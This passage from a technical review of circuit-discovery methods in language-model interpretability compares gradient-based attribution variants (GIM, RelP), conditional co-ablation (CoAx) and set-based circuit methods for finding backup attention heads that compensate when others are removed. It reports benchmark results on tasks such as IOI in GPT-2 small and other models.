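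But halving is correct only if both factors fall to zero. If each falls by a third, from 12 and 15 to 8 and 10, the product falls by 100. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved one predicts 60, so the correction makes the estimate worse. If only one factor changes, the plain gradient is exact and halving it gives half the true change. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 everywhere is an oversimplification.

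### Testing the gradient against joint removal

To find cases of attention self-repair in language models, Edin and colleagues examined the set of weights that each head assigns to earlier positions at each token. They kept a set if it included at least one of the most important 1% of weights, if at least two of its weights were above 0.01, and if the positions with those weights contributed almost equally per unit of weight. They found 65 to 1,200 such sets per prompt on average, depending on the model and dataset. This is a small share of the total, since Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads and a prompt of 336 tokens therefore produces about 172,000 sets.

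In each case they removed the two largest match scores, first separately and then together. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the temperature-adjusted gradient came closer to this joint effect than the plain gradient. They found the same pattern with three match scores, and with stricter and looser definitions of self-repair.

The gap between joint and single effects is expected, because the selection criteria are the conditions under which self-repair should occur. The result for the adjusted gradient is more informative, but it covers only one step of the model. Edin and colleagues measured each effect as the change in $\sum_k g_k w_k$, which treats everything after the attention weights as linear, to stop other components from compensating. The test therefore does not show that GIM's score for a head or an edge matches the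 effect of removing it along with its substitutes elsewhere in the model.

### Results on MIB

Edin and colleagues report that GIM outperformed the other circuit discovery methods on the MIB benchmark as measured by CPR, which rewards circuits that perform well. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, GIM was no better than EAP-IG on average. The table gives CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the slower variant of EAP-IG, which interpolates activations instead of embeddings.

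| Task and model | GIM | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
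| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

GIM beat the standard EAP-IG in three combinations, tied in four and lost in four. It used only one backward pass instead of several.

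Slower methods have results for only a few combinations. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, built ensembles that start edge pruning from EAP-IG scores. Their hybrid ensemble scored 0.04 on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, better than any method in the table. Exact edge patching scored 0.36 on the same task and model.

In a separate test, Edin and colleagues replaced the highest- and lowest-scoring activations with averages, one layer at a time. GIM did much better than EAP, EAP-IG and AtP*'s attention correction in the early layers, while EAP-IG was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. The researchers suggest this is because most of GIM's changes concern attention, which matters more in early layers. If so, GIM's advantage is in different layers from the backup name movers, which are in the last few layers of GPT-2 small.

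### Which change does the work

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens, and tested its three changes separately and together. They removed the highest-scoring tokens cumulatively and recorded the average fall in the output as a share of its original value, so a larger fall is better. The table gives results for FEVER, a dataset in which the model judges whether a document supports a claim. The row without the temperature change is the result at a temperature of 1 from their test of different temperatures, since that setting leaves the softmax unchanged.

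| Gradient | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Temperature only | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Halving only | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Frozen normalisation and halving | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
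| All three (GIM) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Freezing and halving reinforce each other in some of the models, but the temperature change, designed for attention self-repair, adds little. Edin and colleagues conclude that all three changes reinforce one another, because the combined gain far exceeds the sum of the separate gains. However, averaged over the five models, the plain gradient scores 0.37, freezing and halving together score 0.61, and adding the temperature change (GIM) gives 0.60. On three other datasets, adding it raised the average by between 0 and 0.02.

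Qwen-2.5 1.5B accounts for the lower average on FEVER. Its gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models, but Edin and colleagues could not establish that this caused the problem.

Raising the temperature also counteracts ordinary saturation, so when the change helps, substitution may not be the reason. For example, if a head gives one position a weight of 0.998, raising the temperature to 2 increases the gradient about twentyfold, even though no other position is acting as a substitute. Edin and colleagues say they cannot establish a causal link between better estimates of joint effects and more faithful scores.

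### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, also replace the gradient in attribution patching, but with a different aim. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output back over its inputs while trying to keep the total constant from layer to layer. The score is

$$s = (a - a')^\top \rho,$$

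where $\rho$ is a coefficient that replaces the gradient. To compute it, the researcher makes an ordinary backward pass with altered rules for the nonlinear steps:

- **Layer normalisation:** the divisor is a constant, as in GIM.
- **Activation functions:** GPT-2's neurons turn an input $x$ into $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the slope is the neuron's output divided by its input. This is the average slope between zero and the neuron's current value, whereas the gradient is the slope at the current value only.
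- **Gates:** the gradient is halved, as in GIM.
- **Attention:** an optional rule treats the attention weights as constants.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and AtP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped. They used ordinary gradients for attention. The table gives correlations with the exact effects for five of the eight models.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP, RelP | Residual stream: AtP, RelP | Attention outputs: AtP, RelP |
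|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |

The gains are largest in the residual stream and the first MLP, where Nanda had found AtP unreliable. Freezing the divisor probably explains much of the improvement on the stream, because swapping names should hardly change the stream's length, which sets the divisor. For attention outputs, AtP was already good in most of the models, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than RelP. Neither method was accurate in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested.

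These correlations measure how well RelP predicts the effect of patching one component. A method that predicted this effect perfectly would give both components of example A a score of 0. RelP's results are strong evidence that new backward rules can reduce the gradient's error in estimating these single effects, but they do not address the problem that single effects may not add up to the effect of patching the components together.

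In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did test joint removal. They applied RelP to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance, and removing those neurons together left almost none. If the circuit had left out a set of neurons that could do the whole task, the model should have kept working after the removal. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten.

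However, agreement is a favourable task for this test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically on agreement, so there may have been few active substitutes to miss. Arora and colleagues also treated attention weights as constants, which would be a serious problem on IOI because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and they would get no credit for that effect.

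Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB, and Edin and colleagues claim the same for GIM. The CMD comparison above does not include RelP, so it cannot show which of the two is better. *CircuitKIT*, the toolkit that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, still lists relevance propagation among its research-tier methods, which are to be promoted as evidence accumulates.

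Gradient and relevance scores often select different edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared versions of EAP and a relevance-based method that score each token position separately, on ten tasks in which two language models grade text. On average, the two methods' top 200 edges overlapped by 42% (shared edges divided by all edges in either set), far above chance. According to the paper, this partial overlap is consistent with redundancy, where several sparse circuits produce the same behaviour. It is equally consistent with errors in one or both methods. Removing each circuit separately and then both together would help distinguish these explanations.

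### What a single clean run can reveal

Edin and colleagues say that a gradient should estimate the joint effect if the intervention would change several interacting match scores, and the individual effect otherwise. For a component in an early layer, researchers cannot easily tell which case applies, because the number of routes to later heads grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that every intervention changes all the interacting scores.

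In example A, $y = a + b - ab$. If the method halves the gradient through products like this one, the altered gradient for each component is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Both substitutes therefore get a score of 1/2, the same as under EAP-IG, but with a single backward pass. Two components that are both needed also get 1/2 each, so these scores, like EAP-IG's, don't distinguish substitutes from components that are both needed.

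In example B, halving weakens the route through the backup, so the primary's score rises from 0 to $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. The backup's score stays at 0 because it is inactive on both prompts. Raising the temperature or freezing a divisor does not affect the score of a component whose activation does not change between the prompts.

Real backups can be partly active in the clean run. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the IOI backups already produced in the intact model a little under half of what they supplied after the name movers were removed. A modified gradient could in principle credit them for that part. The rest appeared only after the removal, so a method that uses only the clean run has no activation to score for it.

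## Scoring a component after another has been removed

Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also measures components after the primary ones have been removed. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers of the IOI circuit, then ablates each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without $S$. CoAx ranks these components by how much their effect grows when $S$ is removed.

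The effect of a candidate $u$ after the removal of $S$ is

$$E(u \mid S) = E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S).$$

In example B, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1 once the researcher removes $a$. An irrelevant component has no effect whether or not $a$ is present.

### How CoAx measures growth

CoAx looks at every logit, not just the difference between two names. Let $z_\varnothing$ be the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ the logits after the removal of a set $M$. The candidate's two effects are

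$$\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}},$$

and its score is the growth in their size:

$$\text{CoAx}(u) = V(\delta_{u|S}) - V(\delta_u), \qquad V(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$. So $V$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by $p_i$, and the researcher averages it over prompts. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. An ablation that lowers only Mary's logit by 1 has a size of $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. Lowering both logits by 1 has a size of 0, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

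This measure does not require a right answer, so CoAx works on unlabelled prompts. Squaring also discards the sign of an effect, which is useful. The table shows the scores for the small examples, with effect size measured as the squared effect on $y$.

| Relation between $a$ and $b$ | Effect of $b$, intact | Effect of $b$ without $a$ | Interaction | CoAx score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active backup (A) | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
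| Inactive backup (B) | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Erasure | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Chain | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is the same for a backup and an eraser, but their CoAx scores have opposite signs because an eraser's effect shrinks when it has nothing left to erase.

Ignoring the sign of an effect can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the name movers changed the effect of backup head 11.2 from −0.36 to +0.24. On the logit difference alone, the squared effect falls from 0.13 to 0.06, so the score would be negative even though the head has begun to help. A head that increasingly favours the wrong name would get a positive score.

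The logit difference contributes little to the score. For each of the eight documented backups, less than 1% of the squared effect lies along the difference between the two names' logits. The rest comes from other changes to the distribution, such as both names rising or falling relative to other words.

Scoring a candidate takes two forward evaluations per prompt, in addition to one run of the intact model and one of the model without $S$, which all candidates share. The 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers therefore require 284 evaluations per prompt. Scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. But the number of evaluations grows with the number of components, so a full scan of single neurons in a large model is still impractical.

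### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove two results about this comparison. One is that, in example A, no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model can distinguish the backup $b$ from the irrelevant component $n$. Once $a$ is removed, ablating $b$ lowers the output by 1 and ablating $n$ still does nothing, so CoAx gives $b$ a score of 1 and $n$ a score of 0.

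The proof covers only gradients at the clean activations. EAP-IG and GIM use other gradients, which give $b$ a score of 1/2 and $n$ a score of 0, so both methods can distinguish $b$ from $n$.

Neither method can do this in example B if $n$, like $b$, has an activation of 0 on both prompts. CoAx can, because $b$ becomes active in the run without $a$.

The other result identifies what the change in effect consists of:

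$$E(u \mid S) - E(u) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The joint effect $E(S \cup \{u\})$ is the sum of all interactions among the members of $S$ and $u$, including their single effects. Subtracting $E(S)$ removes every term without $u$, and subtracting $E(u)$ removes the candidate's own effect. The remainder is the sum of all interactions between $u$ and one or more members of $S$, which the researcher gets without measuring any of them separately. If $S$ contains three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four.

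In the example of three copies, any one of which suffices, all pairwise interactions are zero. If $S$ contains two of the copies, the effect of removing the third rises from 0 to 1, and this increase comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

If $S$ contains only one copy, CoAx misses the other two, because each compensates when the other is ablated. CoAx can therefore miss backups that also back each other up. The problem looks mild in the IOI circuit. After the name movers are removed, the individual effects of the eight backups on the logit difference add up to about 0.8, compared with a joint effect of 1.02.

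The identity also applies to the effects before CoAx takes their magnitudes. For a completely dormant backup, the score equals the magnitude of the summed interactions. If a component already has an effect, its score also depends on whether the interactions reinforce or oppose that effect. Interactions with different members of $S$ can cancel, and the total does not show which member the candidate replaces.

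### Finding the IOI backups

To test CoAx, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as $S$ and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They counted the eight backups documented by Wang and colleagues as correct and measured the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. They scored the heads by zero ablation and also used zero as the baseline for the gradient methods.

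| Score | Intact model | Without the name movers | Growth from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| EAP-IG | 0.581 | not tested | not tested |

A score of 0.941 means that about eight of the 133 other heads rank above a typical backup, compared with about 45 at 0.665. Both scores come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version reported 0.91 for CoAx and also tested GIM, which scored 0.63 with the same primary set.

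#### The value of the second state

Changing the scoring method within a column makes little difference. In the intact model, exact ablation has no gradient error but still ranks the backups worse than AtP does. Comparing the model's intact and ablated states raises each method's AUC by 0.26 to 0.34, and AtP* then comes within 0.003 of CoAx.

The small examples show why a gradient is good enough once $a$ is removed. In example A, the gradient with respect to $b$ is then $1 - a = 1$ and the activation of $b$ is 1, so AtP gives $b$ a score of 1. In example B, the activation and gradient of $b$ are both 1, so it also scores 1. Both scores equal the exact effect. AtP had missed the backup because it used only runs in which the backup didn't matter.

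Scoring heads in a run without the primary is not enough to identify backups, because heads that matter in both states still score high (middle column). Only one documented backup is among the eight heads with the largest exact effects in that run, a ranking that Gong and colleagues call "conditional energy". Subtracting a head's intact score removes the importance it already had.

Computing AtP in both states takes two forward and two backward passes, about as much computation as six forward passes, compared with 284 for CoAx. With an AUC of 0.911, this makes AtP a good choice for large models. However, AtP requires a specific output measure and detects only effects on that measure. When Gong and colleagues simulated backups whose effects were turned away from the right answer, the AUC of a gradient score taken after the removal fell from 0.95 to 0.59, while that of CoAx stayed at 0.90.

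The low figure for EAP-IG is weak evidence about the standard method. Gong and colleagues scaled the head outputs up from zero, one layer at a time, while the rest of the model ran normally, whereas the standard method blends the embeddings of two prompts. In example A, if $a$ and $b$ are in different layers, $a$ stays at 1 while $b$ changes. The gradient of $b$ remains zero, so this variant loses the advantage that standard EAP-IG has over AtP. They also averaged signed EAP-IG scores over prompts, so positive and negative scores could cancel, but averaged absolute scores for AtP.

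#### How strong the recovery is

The top of the CoAx ranking is less impressive than its AUC. Four of the eight documented backups are among its top eight heads, and six are among its top 20. AtP* has none in its top eight. The AUCs are uncertain because they are based on only eight documented backups. The 95% intervals do not overlap (0.885 to 0.986 for CoAx and 0.471 to 0.828 for AtP*), but small differences between good methods mean little.

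Several simple alternatives do about as well:

- **Co-activation** measures how closely the strength of a head's output follows that of the name movers from prompt to prompt. It reaches 0.93 without removing anything. This does not contradict the proof about intact-state scores, because co-activation compares each head with the primaries instead of scoring it in isolation. Some of its success comes from preferring late layers, where all eight backups are. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in the last three layers, co-activation fell to 0.776 and CoAx to 0.909.
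- **The change in a head's direct contribution** to the logit difference reaches 0.971. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct influence after the same knockout, so this score has an advantage. It also tends to pick out head 10.7, the negative name mover whose suppression weakens.
- **The ratio of the two effects**, instead of their difference, reaches 0.984 and places all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept the difference as their main score, partly because the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

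The labels came from a knockout, so they might be biased towards any method that uses one. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the five backups they had identified from the intact model alone. CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. Across 20 variations of the criteria for choosing these heads, CoAx scored between 0.970 and 0.992.

### Does it matter which heads are removed?

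The recovery depends on removing the heads that the backups replace. To test whether removing any three important heads would disturb the model enough to make the same backups stand out, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When each of these served as the primary set, the average AUC was 0.40.

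Other parts of the IOI circuit also worked less well as primary sets, with an AUC of 0.688 for the S-inhibition heads and 0.359 for the induction heads. Using an incomplete primary set did no harm, as the AUC was 0.94 with one name mover and 0.97 with two. Adding heads from outside the circuit to all three name movers did more harm, with an AUC of 0.92 for one added head and 0.74 for four.

Normalisation does not cause the result either. Holding every divisor at its value in the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983, mainly because the effects of the other heads no longer grew along with those of the backups.

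### Testing what the selected heads do

A high AUC shows agreement with a list. Gong and colleagues also intervened on the eight heads that each method ranked highest, in three ways:

- **Freezing:** they removed the name movers and held the selected heads at their intact outputs, then measured the further fall in the logit difference.
- **Completion:** they added the selected heads to an IOI circuit without backups and measured its incompleteness, the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to damage. Without additions it was 0.47.
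- **Knockout:** they removed the selected heads along with the name movers, and measured how far the logit difference then was from its value after removing the name movers and the documented backups.

| Heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Distance in knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
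| Conditional energy | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Freezing the CoAx heads confirms that their response helps the model recover. But freezing the heads chosen by AtP* or by co-activation causes larger losses, even though AtP* chose no documented backups. One likely reason is that freezing also blocks recovery that comes from weaker erasure. McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in negative name movers. Holding one of these heads at its intact output keeps that suppression at full strength, so the logit difference falls a great deal, although the head was never a substitute.

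Adding the CoAx heads to the circuit halves its incompleteness, which is a larger reduction than the documented backups give. The heads selected by conditional energy reduce it further, although only one of them is a documented backup. A circuit can apparently match the model's response to damage if it contains the heads that matter most in the damaged model, whether or not those heads took over from the removed ones. The completion test therefore supports scoring heads in the damaged model more than it supports subtracting their scores in the intact model.

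In the knockout test, CoAx comes closest to matching the effect of removing the documented backups, but its distance of 0.99 is large compared with the intact logit difference of 2.57, and random heads are not much further away at 1.24. Its advantage is clearer when measured over the full next-token distribution, where the divergence from the documented knockout is 0.17 for CoAx and 0.47 for random heads.

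### Beyond the name movers

No other circuit has a comparable list of backup heads, so the remaining tests use other standards. In one test, Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each group. They then froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it helped the model recover, and compared these measurements with the CoAx ranking.

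The rank correlation between CoAx scores and how much each head repairs was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The mean was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate-token heads. Many heads hardly contribute to recovery, so their order is mostly noise, and this lowers the correlation. Even so, the correlation is far too weak to justify using CoAx scores to estimate how much each head repairs.

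They also tested eight models from six families, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama, on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. They divided the resulting fall in the log probability of the repeated tokens by the fall for ten random heads. CoAx beat random choice in all eight models, but so did AtP*. The table gives the averages over families, with a separate column for Qwen2.5-7B because its results dominate several of the averages.

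| Ten heads chosen by | Average gain over random | Qwen2.5-7B | Average without Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 6.70 | 22.46 | 3.55 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | 6.86 | 22.36 | 3.76 |
| AtP | 6.59 | 22.36 | 3.43 |
| Single ablation | 4.20 | 3.15 | 4.41 |
| Next strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.68 | 3.77 |

Also scoring components after another has been removed gives no consistent advantage here. AtP and AtP* used only the intact model, and when Qwen is excluded, even single ablation did better than CoAx on average.

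Some induction heads are redundant. In an earlier version of the paper, removing GPT-2 small's documented induction heads lowered the log probability by only 0.27, but removing both these heads and the ones CoAx chose lowered it by 8.5. Gong and colleagues explained there that several similar heads do the same job at the same time, so the extra heads are already active and easy to find. CoAx is most useful for finding backups that are nearly inactive in the intact model, and so far researchers have documented such heads individually only in the IOI circuit.

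### The labels and the choice of ablation

The main result therefore depends on the labels given to eight heads. Wang and colleagues found that four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two copy the subject, which is the wrong answer. Later experiments gave conflicting results about which of the eight respond when the name movers are removed.

*ObserverBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the effects of interventions, uses the same eight heads and reports that mean-ablating whole groups reproduces the known backup behaviour. This supports treating the eight as a group but does not show whether each head belongs in it.

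Which heads count as backups also depends on the type of ablation. CoAx's AUC was 0.941 with zero ablation, 0.974 with mean and 0.961 with resample. Single ablation's AUC rose more, from 0.603 to 0.753, when Gong and colleagues used means instead of zeros, so its poor result is partly due to using zeros.

Ahmad and colleagues give a reason to expect that changing the ablation will change the sizes of heads' responses but not their ranking. If a later head responds linearly to the primary's signal, its contribution changes in proportion to how far the ablation moves that signal. For a single primary, a stronger ablation therefore increases the response of every such head by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. More heads would still pass a fixed threshold for being called a backup after the stronger ablation.

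The dose also varies between pairs of prompts. If a primary's activations on the two prompts differ little, zero or mean ablation can be a very large dose. An average over prompts may therefore depend heavily on those where the primary carried the least information.

### Choosing the primary set

CoAx finds the components that replace a given set of primary components, so a researcher has to identify the primary set first. In the IOI test, Gong and colleagues could rely on years of earlier work. In a new circuit, the primary set would normally come from a gradient method, which may miss the primaries for the same reason it misses their backups.

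In example B, a researcher could use GradDrop to find the primary and then CoAx to find the backup, as long as they did not use exact patching between these steps and rule out the primary as a result.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gong and colleagues tried this kind of sequence on IOI, starting from the three heads that AtP ranked highest. Removing these heads lowered the logit difference by 1.28. Also removing four heads chosen by CoAx lowered it by 3.11, compared with 1.69 for four random heads. But adding AtP's next four heads instead gave equally faithful circuits. The heads CoAx selected when starting from AtP's top three were also less clearly dormant than those it selected when starting from the documented name movers.

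## Scoring sets of components instead of single ones

CoAx finds substitutes for components that a researcher has already identified. Finding a component and its substitutes at the same time requires testing sets of components, and the researcher first has to decide what the set should contain. For example, if either of two paths is enough to produce a behaviour, the circuit could include one or both.

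### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into three kinds of gate, each with one component that receives input from several senders. An AND gate responds only if all its senders are active, an OR gate responds fully if any one of them is, and an ADDER gate responds with their sum.

Each gate is built in a one-layer toy transformer. Two heads write to the residual stream, and a later step turns their sum $x$ into $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for ADDER, where $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is the larger of $z$ and 0. Each head writes 1, except for one head in the ADDER gate, which writes 1.5.

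| Gate | Output with both heads | With one | With neither | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising one sender at a time misses OR gates, and denoising one at a time misses AND gates.

The smallest circuit that works on its own needs every sender of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one sender of each OR gate, because a second adds nothing. A circuit whose removal disables the model needs only one sender of each AND gate, but every sender of each OR gate, because the model would otherwise still work using the one left out.

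Chen and colleagues use "completeness" for this effect of removing the circuit. Wang and colleagues' stricter criterion requires the circuit to match the model both when they are intact and when they are damaged, so the circuit must include all the senders of every gate.

Removal is a weak test when gates form a chain. If an AND gate and an OR gate both feed a final ADDER gate, cutting the ADDER's two inputs disables everything, so a circuit made of only those two edges would pass the test even though it includes none of the earlier steps. The rule about senders therefore applies only to gates that feed directly into the output.

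#### Combining noising and denoising

To find every sender, Chen and colleagues run an existing discovery method in both directions and combine the results. Their version of ACDC removes an edge only if the harms from noising and denoising it add up to less than the tolerance. For Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, they train one mask in each direction and average the two. For EAP, they add the scores from the clean and corrupted gradients. This should rank edges in the same order as scoring them with the average of the two gradients, a simple baseline that did nearly as well as EAP-IG in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

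Comparing the two directions also classifies the edges. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it also contains weak ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method mislabels them as AND.

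Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit harmed the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined method also gave more consistent results across random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

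The combined circuits were clearly more faithful than the noising circuits for EAP, but not for ACDC or Edge Pruning. The rule predicts this, because a faithful circuit needs only one sender of each OR gate, and those two methods already find one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a clear gain in faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better.

On IOI, the OR gates mostly combined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates combined heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. The edges from the three name movers to the output were ADDER edges, which fits Gong and colleagues' finding that removing all three has an effect about equal to the sum of their individual effects.

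None of the three gates can represent one sender switching another off, which is what happens to the backup in example B. The combined method therefore finds both components in example A but still misses the backup in example B, which is inactive on both prompts.

### Training for a circuit that works alone

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train scores directly on the performance of whole circuits. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step then works as follows:

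1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $s_i$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is a constant that makes the weights sum to $k$.
3. Run the clean prompt, replacing each component's output with $\alpha_i$ times its recomputed value plus $1-\alpha_i$ times its corrupted value.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model does better on the task.

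Because the budget changes at every step, one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes. The result is a single ranking in which each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

The method patches everything outside the circuit, so a circuit scores well if it works on its own. In example A, the output with partial weights is $\alpha_a + \alpha_b - \alpha_a\alpha_b$. If the two weights must sum to 1, splitting them equally gives an output of 0.75, while putting all the weight on one component gives 1. Any small difference between the weights therefore tends to grow during training. Once one component is in the circuit, adding the other raises the output no more than adding an irrelevant component would.

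The same formula holds in example B, because the backup recomputes when the primary's weight falls. Training could therefore keep the backup and drop the primary. The resulting circuit would be perfectly faithful even though its only component does nothing in the intact model.

Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on MIB's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. They also point out that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high scores at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. Another flaw they identify is that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. For example, a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the last half of the curve alone, where faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

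### Pinning a backup

An alternative is to patch the whole circuit and measure how much performance drops. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this and also provides a way to stop backup components from responding.

The idea comes from a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it. Billy's rock never hits it, but would have broken it if Suzy's had not. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle and imagine that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Philosophers call a fact held fixed like this a witness.

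In a neural network, the witnesses $W$ are components downstream of the patched set $S$, and the researcher pins them at their clean values:

$$E(S; W) = m(\text{clean run}) - m(\text{clean run with } S \text{ patched and } W \text{ pinned}).$$

In example B, pinning the backup at 0 while patching the primary lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the primary gets its full effect of 1. The backup's own effect is still 0. In example A, patching either component while pinning the other has no effect, because the other's clean value of 1 is enough to produce the output. Pinning therefore reveals a primary with a dormant backup, but not either of two active substitutes.

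Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices of $S$ and $W$ and call the result a witness-integrated set effect. In the IOI circuit, the effect without witnesses was 0.74 for the backup name movers and 0.14 for the name movers. With witnesses, the name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

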